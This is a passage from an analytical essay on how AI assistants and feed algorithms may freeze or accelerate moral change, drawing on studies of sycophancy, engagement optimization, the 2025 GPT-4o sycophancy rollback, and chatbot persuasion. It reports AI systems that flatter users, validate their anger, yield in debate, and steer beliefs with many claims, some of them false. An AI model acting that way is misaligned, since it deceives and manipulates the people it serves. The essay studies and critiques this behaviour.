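Suppose equal numbers of villagers and city people rate how wrong it is to keep hens in cages, from 0 to 10. Villagers average 3 and city people average 7, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is then 4 within each group and 4 between the groups. Assistants could change these figures in several ways:

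| What the assistant does | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls everyone a fifth of the way toward 5 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Pulls everyone a fifth of the way toward their own group's average | 2.56 | 4 |
| Agrees with each user, who stays put | 4 | 4 |
| Agrees so strongly that each user moves a fifth further from 5 | 5.76 | 5.76 |

Majority tuning predicts the first row if everyone uses the same model. The second could happen if villagers and city people used different models, each tuned to its own customers. Each group would become more uniform, but the groups would not move closer together. Measuring only total variety would show a modest fall and hide the division. The last two rows show mild and strong sycophancy.

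Some evidence fits the first row. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking with AI narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Heavy AI users' essays became more neutral, and in the study by Agarwal and others, Indian writers moved toward Western styles. But the essays and the Indian study show what people wrote rather than what they believed, and the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were new to the participants.

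Other evidence looks more like the third row. When Jiang and colleagues had people debate with chatbots, the chatbots gave way far more than the people did. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Judging faces is much simpler than judging right and wrong, but an assistant that always agreed would presumably also change few moral judgements.

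A detail of Jakesch's experiment helps reconcile these results. When the researchers first tested their slanted assistant, it continued the writer's argument if the writer argued strongly against its assigned side. They had to insert a second hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to keep it arguing for that side. Ordinary assistants don't usually have such an instruction, so they may influence people mainly before those people have committed to a view.

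If that's right, people will converge on questions they haven't thought much about and stay divided on those where they've already taken sides. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it, but the AI assistants in Williams-Ceci's study also shifted views on the death penalty, where entrenched views are common. The WildChat analysis doesn't help much, because it pools users instead of dividing them into groups and because neither mechanism obviously predicts that value-laden diversity would fall with GPT-4 and rise with GPT-3.5.

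The balance may change as assistants learn more about their users. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) found that telling a model the speaker's occupation in one sentence widened the range of opinions it gave far more than asking it to consider diverse perspectives. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, July 2026) used a mathematical model of writing style to show that a shared assistant can pull writers toward one style, while personalized assistants can keep their styles different. The model doesn't cover opinions, but if they behave the same way, personalization would protect variety. Attitudes could still freeze, because opposing camps can stay as far apart as ever while nobody in them changes their mind.

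## Is the cause engagement or the satisfaction of preferences?

Companies personalize assistants partly because people come back to an assistant that suits them. Critics of chatbots and social media often blame this commercial motive for the harm they see, since a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to build whatever keeps them there. If the motive is also what threatens moral change, a charity could build an assistant that posed little threat. But if the threat comes from giving people what they prefer, the charity's assistant would be nearly as bad.

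### One question, three assistants

A developer can judge an assistant by people's behaviour, such as how long they use it and whether they return the next day. Designing a system to maximize these measures is called engagement optimization. She can also use immediate ratings, which are people's ratings of an answer just after they read it. Preference tuning mostly learns from these. Or she can aim to satisfy people's considered preferences, which are what they would want from the assistant if they were well informed and had thought it over.

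Suppose Ruth has paid a deposit on a French bulldog puppy. A colleague tells her that it's cruel to breed dogs with such flat faces, because many of them struggle to breathe. She asks an AI assistant whether it's wrong to buy one.

An assistant trained on behaviour gives her a short answer, then asks if she'd like to see what breeders have been saying about the vets who want a ban. She says yes. Over the next forty minutes she learns a lot about the feud and gets twelve suggested names for the puppy, and she comes back the next evening.

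An assistant trained on immediate ratings tells her that only a caring owner would ask, and that choosing a responsible breeder matters most. She gives the reply a thumbs-up and puts her phone away after two minutes.

An assistant that served her considered preferences would tell her that many of these dogs have trouble breathing all their lives, that some need surgery, and that testing the parents lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. She would give no rating and go to bed annoyed, but a month later she would be glad she knew, whether or not she bought the puppy. Only this assistant would give a serious answer to her colleague's objection, yet it would do worst on both of the things a developer can easily count.

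### How behaviour can misreport what people want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only to make its users happy, not to profit, but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

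The model's user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side, and she sees items such as posts or videos one at a time. Four quantities describe her visit:

- v is the average value of an item to her thoughtful side, for as long as she still has a reason to be there.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still has a reason to go on.
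- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

At first she gets something out of the visit. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two parts together gives:

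- expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. With v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8, the formulas give these results as the content becomes more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
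| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The platform can see only the middle column, which keeps improving until she abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content differs only in moreishness, the content that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 with no moreishness, she would see 10 items and gain 20. If q stayed at 0.8 and p rose to about 0.83, she would also see 10 items but gain only 5. The platform can't tell from session length which of these has happened. Moreish content may also be more valuable, in which case benefit and session length rise together up to a point. The paper recommends collecting some other kind of data, even a little.

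This undermines the idea that profit is the whole problem, because a charity that had only usage data would make the same mistakes. The model isn't about morality, though, and it leaves out the impulse to stop reading, which probably matters most for moral change. In the model, impulse only keeps people reading. Ruth might close the app as soon as it mentions breathing trouble, although on reflection she would want to know. A platform that judged content by session length would then count a useful objection as bad content.

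### Asking people instead of watching them

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what people engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

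The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
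| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement and stated preference differed on Twitter. The company's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet they said they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen anyway.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person had most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

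So the feed became more pleasant partly by removing criticism of its reader. Some of that criticism was probably abuse, but a person who sees none of it loses one way of learning that others object to what they do. The result is exploratory, and the pool of tweets was tiny. About half of the pool had been chosen for engagement, so readers may have had little polite disagreement to choose from. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. People also judged the tweets straight after reading them, so these stated preferences are closer to immediate ratings than to considered preferences.

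*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with moral and personal values, such as tradition, caring for others or success. The study covered 715 Americans on X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Their stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed and −0.15 with the values the algorithm boosted, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal. In a replication, the correlation with the boosted values was slightly positive for Republicans and still clearly negative for Democrats.

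### Outrage and agreement

Feeds and assistants seem to push moral attitudes in opposite directions. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. People who got more likes and retweets when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again (Yale Alumni Magazine), although people in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is already common, responded less to this feedback.

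Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later experiment that Brady led on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, each of 2,000 users saw one of three feeds. Before the election, the feed ranked by engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the feed that showed the newest posts first. After the election, it contained nearly 80% more.

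More outrage could speed up moral change. Ruth might never have heard about the dogs' breathing if an angry vet's post hadn't reached her colleague, and campaigners have often needed conflict to get a hearing. A seven-week experiment also suggests that feeds can shift opinions rather than freeze them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one in 2023 moved their political opinions in a conservative direction.

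But a feed full of conflict doesn't necessarily make people readier to reconsider. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, but it led them to underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a set of four experiments with 7,295 participants, likewise found that engagement ranking distorted people's sense of what was normal, which could keep dissenters quiet. In Epstein's study, X gave the biggest boost to conformity, security and tradition, and demoted caring and concern for all people, values that reformers have often appealed to.

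Ratings reward agreement instead, which tends to prevent argument. For a chatbot, though, engagement and ratings probably favour much the same answers, so developers who care about moral change may have little reason to prefer engagement. On X, people reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this is how disliked values get boosted, although they haven't tested it causally. When Ruth talks to a chatbot, she has no audience and no stranger to correct, so if it offends her, she'll probably close it. In the experiments by Cheng and others, people rated the agreeable AI more highly and were more willing to use it again.

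### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, fully released on 25 April 2025, is the best-documented case of ratings going wrong. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the users' results more weight than the experts' concerns.

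By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good.

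Commercial pressure may have played a part, since OpenAI's trials also track how much people use a model. But the thumbs-up signal would have had the same bias if a charity had used it.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which gave sycophantic answers less than half as often in OpenAI's own tests on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, and it soon adjusted GPT-5 to sound warmer. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about one user in a thousand still chose it each day, by the company's count. Only subscribers could choose it by then, so that figure understates how many people would have liked to keep it.

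The protesters had used GPT-4o for months, so their preference was more than a momentary impulse. They weren't necessarily asking for flattery, because they missed the version from after the April repair, and many praised its warmth or its writing. Even so, a company that followed its customers' stated wishes would have kept the more flattering model.

### Subscriptions and advertising

Chatbot companies now earn money in several ways, which create different incentives. A subscriber pays the same amount however much she uses the assistant, within limits, and every message uses computing power. The company therefore gains more from her renewal than from longer conversations. Renewal reflects a month of experience, so it is a better guide to considered preferences than a click, but someone who enjoys being flattered will also renew.

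Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that sells ads has more reason to keep people using its product, as social media companies do. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that ads wouldn't influence the answers and that it didn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, partly because ads would create an incentive to maximize engagement. These are the companies' own statements, and outsiders can't easily check what a model's training rewards.

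Platforms may lose little money by not optimizing for engagement. Milli and colleagues report that some platforms already use surveys in their rankings and have found that this can help retain users. On Bluesky, a feed that limited the reach of extreme and very frequent posters was more enjoyable after the election than the engagement feed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment with 1,256 X users in which reordering feeds changed hostility between political camps and slightly reduced time on the site. In these feed studies, people often said they preferred the less engaging option. But people often prefer flattering assistants, so a company that makes its assistant less flattering may lose customers as well as the time they spend using it.

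### What would remain without the commercial incentives

Suppose a public library ran Ruth's assistant, with no ads, no subscriptions and no interest in how long she stayed. The library would have no reason to show her the feud, but it would still need some way to tell good answers from bad ones. If it asked users like Ruth, they would give a thumbs-up to the answers that excused them. If it ignored their ratings, the librarians would have to guess what Ruth would want on reflection. Either way, some of the problem would remain without the profit motive.

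There is a good argument that even an assistant that somehow served considered preferences perfectly would slow moral change. People can only reflect with the ideas available to them. An American office manager in 1965 could have thought all week about his flirting without arriving at the concept of sexual harassment, because women hadn't yet compared their stories and named it. They did that by making trouble, which most managers would have preferred to avoid, perhaps even on reflection. Many people may sincerely want a quiet life, and a perfect assistant would respect that. It would also serve its user's preferences, not those of others affected by the user's choices, such as the secretary or the bulldog.

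The opposing argument is that considered preferences depend on reasons, so they change when new reasons appear. Once the women had told their stories, an assistant serving a manager who wanted to behave decently would have had to pass them on, probably years before he would otherwise have heard them. People would then respond to new reasons faster than they do now, which is the opposite of a freeze. Attitudes might eventually change less often, but only because fewer good objections were going unheard.

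The second argument seems stronger for people like Ruth, who want to do right but lack a fact, than for people who know the facts and profit from ignoring them. By 1833 British slave owners had heard the case against slavery for half a century, and many would still have preferred, after any amount of reflection, to keep their income. Parliament overruled them and paid them £20 million in compensation. An assistant that perfectly served their considered preferences would have kept helping them run their plantations.

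## Could AI speed up moral change?

An assistant could also argue with the slave owner in private, at any hour, for as long as he would listen, drawing on the pamphlets and sermons written against slavery. In recent experiments, chatbots have changed people's minds on many subjects, including moral ones, although Kenward and Sinclair predicted that machines would be poor at moral persuasion.

People who expect AI to speed up moral change claim that it can change moral views and that it can help people rethink them. These claims need different evidence. Change is reflective when it follows from a person's own weighing of reasons, and steered when someone else decides what she ends up believing. A chatbot that could persuade planters to free the people they enslaved, but could just as easily persuade them to buy more, would be very good at changing moral views without helping anyone rethink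 them.

### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results overall.

To see whether the chatbots changed how people judge, the researchers used 20 dilemmas about whether to do something harmful. In ten of them the harm leads to a better outcome, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten it doesn't, and both theories reject it. A method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013 turns the answers into two scores:

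- utilitarian score, U = share of harms rejected when they don't pay off − share rejected when they do
- rule-based score, D = share of harms rejected when they do pay off / (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten harmful acts whose benefits don't outweigh the harm and six of the ten whose benefits do. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, which the researchers assigned at random, and then gave their own answer. Two weeks later they answered alone again. In the table, 0 is the average across all participants and rounds, and 1 is about one standard deviation.

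| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (60 people) | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based (60 people) | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian (64 people) | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian (64 people) | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own theory by more than 0.8 and had no significant effect on the other score. Two weeks later, 72% of the rule-based shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the rule-based shift faded somewhat while the utilitarian one held, because only the rule-based decline was statistically significant. But the two percentages are close, so the study gives little reason to think that one shift lasts longer than the other.

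Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how people's answers would have changed if they had answered the same dilemmas three times without one. But the chatbots were assigned at random, and the two groups' answers changed in different ways, so the chatbots' arguments almost certainly caused the difference. The same arguments from a person or on a printed page might have had as much effect.

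It's also unclear whether people adopted new principles or only changed their answers. Lyu and colleagues argue that people had internalized the principles, since mere politeness would have worn off in two weeks. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so someone who remembers deciding that it was wrong to sacrifice one person for five can repeat that answer without having adopted any principle.

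### Fewer votes for new policies

The second study had 274 American participants, and this time a comparison group answered the dilemmas alone. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.63 higher than this group on rules and 0.60 lower on consequences. People who talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.61 higher on consequences and about the same on rules. The comparison group had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference might come from spending longer on each dilemma. Extra time wouldn't explain why the two chatbots shifted scores on consequences in opposite directions.

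Everyone then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, and torture in the interrogation of terrorists. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based scores, which lowered their agreement with ten of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

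These are indirect effects, which estimate how much the chatbot changed people's policy views by changing their moral scores. The estimates assume that nothing else affected both the score and the view, and an indirect effect can be significant even when two groups support a policy equally on average. So the study is weaker evidence about votes than about dilemmas.

Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They reasoned that people who think in rules tend to feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, so voting for a new policy feels riskier to them than leaving things alone. If they are right, a chatbot with firm moral rules could both change people's moral outlook and make them resist reform. But many of the policies involve force or killing, which people who think in rules might reject even if the policies were long established. Researchers could distinguish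 these explanations by asking half the participants about introducing a policy and the other half about repealing it.

### How far a conversation moves people

Shorter conversations seem to change how people judge everyday wrongs. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four of the acts, and chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs for the other four.

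The chatbot argued for leniency when the rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts it had defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. It had argued for strictness with 26 of them, and their average rating of the acts it had argued against rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

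This design nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to drift toward the middle anyway, and the comparison acts started too near the middle to show that drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation for their result. Choosing the direction at random would have been a simpler safeguard. The study had 53 participants, so the result needs repeating.

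The largest recent persuasion experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. In each session, a participant rated one of ten statements about British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether the persuader was human, and rated the statement again.

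People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further toward the persuader's side than people who chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to an AI moved another 4.6 points. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6p on average, and an AI raised them by 21.3p.

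When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points still matters. American support for same-sex marriage, which grew unusually fast, rose by only about 1.7 percentage points a year. The units differ, since one is an average rating and the other a share of people, but a single 14-minute conversation seems to have had a lasting effect. That effect would be worth having if it added up over many conversations, but nobody has tested whether it does.

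Only some of this research concerns morality. Lyu and Teng measured moral judgements directly. Hackenburg's team measured donations, which are moral behaviour of a sort, though low-stakes, and policy views, which are often partly moral. Other well-known results are less closely related to morality. Chatbots have shifted voters' preferences between candidates and, in a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and others, weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. There is therefore good evidence that chatbots can change people's answers to moral questions for a couple of weeks, but nobody has tracked those answers for as long as Hackenburg's team tracked policy views.

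### Advisers that help people think

Besides persuading people, AI could speed up moral change by helping them apply the principles they already hold. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", which would take a person's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and work out what those principles imply. They based it on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no biases. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that people often fail by their own standards because of bias, limited attention and the difficulty of the question. The hope is that AI could help with these problems even if it left people's values alone.

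People tend to profess more progressive values than they live by, so an AI adviser that pointed out the inconsistency might often push them toward reform. For example, a man who says he cares about animals would learn how the chickens he eats are treated, and would have to change either his diet or his stated values.

The adviser's conclusions could also lead people to change their principles. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine someone who asks for strictly utilitarian advice, finds it far too demanding and adopts a milder view. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements the search for reflective equilibrium.

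Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggested a Socratic version of the proposal in 2020, in which an assistant asks questions instead of giving verdicts, to test whether a person's reasons are clear, consistent and based on facts. The philosopher Benjamin Lang doubts that such an assistant could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks. For example, asking a baker how his cheapest supplier treats its hens is more likely to make him reconsider his moral views than asking whether the supplier is reliable.

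Noticing that a question is a moral one is also the ability researchers have tested least. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. All but one of the papers tested the models' verdicts, and fewer than half asked for reasons. Almost all gave the model a scenario with the morally relevant details already picked out. Only one required the model to find those details in a stream of raw information.

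Three-quarters of the papers scored models against a reference answer, often the judgement of ordinary people or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there may be no correct answer to score against. The practice can also hinder moral change. A test that used the Bristol public of 1750 as its reference would have failed any model that condemned the slave trade, and a developer who trained for a high score would have removed that view.

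### Which self should the adviser serve?

An adviser that works from a person's own values must decide what to do when those values seem to change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be, and gives advice that should bring her closer to the second.

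Suppose a woman who wants to be a vegetarian is staying with a family that offers her a meat dish. Her adviser suggests that she politely decline, and she replies that she no longer cares about being a vegetarian. There are three possible explanations:

1. The adviser misunderstood her, and she never had that ambition.
2. She has changed her mind.
3. She still thinks she shouldn't eat meat, but the food smells good and she is making excuses. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will.

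An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values a user started with, so it treats a real change of mind as a lapse. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now, so it goes along with every excuse. In the DeepMind model of personal assistants, dropping anchor corresponds to a very low learning rate and chasing the horizon to a very high one. That model didn't include values the user was still trying to acquire, so it couldn't represent Lang's difficulty. An adviser anchored in her present values can't easily help her aspire to new ones, because the new ones don't yet look worth having when judged by the values she has now.

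Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. When the user says she has changed, the adviser asks what happened and what she thinks now, and she can ask it to justify its doubts. It demands more explanation when the change is sudden, large and hard to account for. It also considers her feelings, since guilt suggests she still holds the old value, while a sense that it has become foreign to her suggests she has really given it up. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser keeps its existing picture of her.

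Lang discusses an awkward case for this approach, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the men hunting for him, although he believes this is wrong and feels guilty. Because his change is sudden and large and he can't justify it, someone applying Lang's clues would take it for weakness of will, and an adviser that supported Huck's considered values would have told him to hand Jim over. Lang accepts that guilt is fallible evidence and that an impulse a person can't yet defend may be the beginning of a better value. But an adviser that defaults to a person's considered values will be wrong most often in cases like Huck's, where sympathy has moved beyond the morality he was taught.

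Personal advisers would also serve people with terrible ambitions, such as a committed eugenicist. Lang suggests that developers could exclude values well outside what is now acceptable in public discussion, although he prefers to rely on the scrutiny that reasoning together provides. Excluding such values would lead directly to a freeze, because the same filter in 1700 would also have excluded a Quaker who called slaveholding a sin.

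Lang also considers the worry that the adviser would shape the values it is supposed to follow. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and then change to fit it. Lang replies that advertisers, friends and politicians already influence people constantly, that users could choose how forceful their adviser is, and that developers could make a cautious style the default. This reply is weakest for isolated people who consult the adviser about everything, because they lack friends who would notice them being led.

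### A chatbot built to disagree

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think that most of these advisers are aimed at the wrong problem. People may reason badly, but on subjects such as abortion and war they also avoid talking to anyone who disagrees, because it can cost them friends or a reputation. Their prototype, CONSIDER, gives people someone to disagree with in private. It works in five stages:

1. The user picks a subject from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified.
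2. A chatbot asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary that she can correct.
3. A separate AI agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her, including that person's values and the points on which they won't give way.
4. Another agent argues from that profile. It gives reasons, asks her to clarify hers, and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
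5. Other agents analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed, which values mattered most, and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

Writing the opposing profile in advance is meant to keep the chatbot from drifting toward its user's views. This is a sensible precaution because the chatbots in the study by Jiang and others gave way readily, and a minority's influence seems to depend heavily on consistency.

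The design follows John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an opposing view may be true, may be partly true, or may at least help people understand why they hold their own. It therefore counts as a success when a user keeps the same opinion but understands it better. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticize other tools for treating movement toward the middle of an opinion scale as progress. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, grown tired, or deferred to a confident-sounding AI, and the score would be the same in each case.

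Sixteen experts tried the chatbot CONSIDER in February 2026 and identified several risks. People might come to prefer talking to it over talking to each other, treat the conversation as a debate to win, or hold their views more firmly when challenged. They might also gradually replace their own wording of their beliefs with the chatbot's. No trial has yet compared its users with people who don't use it.

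CONSIDER also offers only subjects that people already argue about, such as immigration, abortion and war. But the moral changes that a freeze would prevent tend to begin with practices that hardly anyone questions. The slave trade, for example, would not have been on a list of Britain's most divisive issues in 1750.

### The same power can hold people in place

Most of the evidence that AI can change moral views is equally evidence that it can keep them as they are. In Lyu's experiments, the same model moved people toward judging by rules or by consequences, depending on its instructions. Teng's chatbot made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Costello and others, who had used chatbots to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, reported in 2026 that chatbots could also convince people to believe them.

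Suppose 20 of 100 villagers think it's wrong to keep hens in cages, and each villager has one conversation with an AI as persuasive as those in Hackenburg's experiments. If the AI argues against cages and 48% of the other 80 villagers change their minds, about 58 will oppose cages. If it defends cages and 48% of the 20 objectors change their minds, about ten objectors will be left. This calculation is crude, because some people change their answer without any persuasion and most of the effect fades within months. But reform movements start out small, and the example shows that a persuasive AI can halve one as easily as it can turn it into a majority.

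Because persuasive effects fade, the view people hear repeatedly probably has an advantage. A campaign might pay for one conversation with each villager, while an ordinary assistant talks to them every day. If majority tuning has given that assistant the common view of cages, it can reinforce that view whenever they ask about eggs. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents, but could also shift power to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

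Greater persuasiveness also doesn't mean better reasons. Hackenburg's AIs seem to have beaten human debaters largely by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 conditions, the number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

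That looks more like steering than reflection, though it isn't conclusive. A person who hears 37 claims may be swayed by their number, or may be more likely to hear the one that matters to her. The evidence on moral advice is also mixed. In one study, people followed ChatGPT's advice without being given reasons, but in another they rarely adopted badly justified advice.

### How to tell reflection from steering

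Nobody seems to have run a trial that directly measured whether an AI adviser makes people reflect on their moral attitudes. Lyu and colleagues relied on how long the change in attitudes lasted as a sign of reflection, but an opinion that an AI steered someone toward can also last. The closest measure may be intellectual humility, which Ibrahim and others tested in a three-week experiment. People who used a sycophantic AI scored almost the same as people who used a neutral one.

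Asking people whether they stand by their new view wouldn't be enough either. In the experiments on slanted writing assistants, telling people about the slant didn't reduce its effect. They may have agreed with the arguments on reflection, or been unable to undo an influence they knew about.

A better test would let people hear both sides in different orders. Suppose two groups both start at an average of 5 on how wrong it is to cage hens, from 0 to 10. One talks to a chatbot that defends cages, the other to one that condemns them, and a week later they swap. There are three simple patterns the researchers might find:

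| Final average, cages defended first | Final average, cages condemned first | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Both groups weighed the same arguments and reached the same view |
| 6 | 4 | People followed whichever chatbot they heard last |
| 4 | 6 | People stuck with whichever chatbot they heard first |

The first pattern would need a further check, because the chatbot that condemns cages might simply push harder than the other one. So the researchers should also vary the quality of the arguments while keeping their number and length the same. If people are reflecting and can check the claims, true and relevant claims should move them further than false or irrelevant ones. A chatbot that moves people just as far with bad arguments is steering them, even if it steers them toward abolishing cages.

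Another test would be to ask people about cases the chatbot never mentioned. Someone who has been persuaded that hens shouldn't suffer for cheap eggs, and has thought about why, will probably have something to say about pigs. She might decide that pigs are different, but she should be able to explain the difference. Someone who has only accepted the conclusion about hens will answer the question about pigs much as she would have before.

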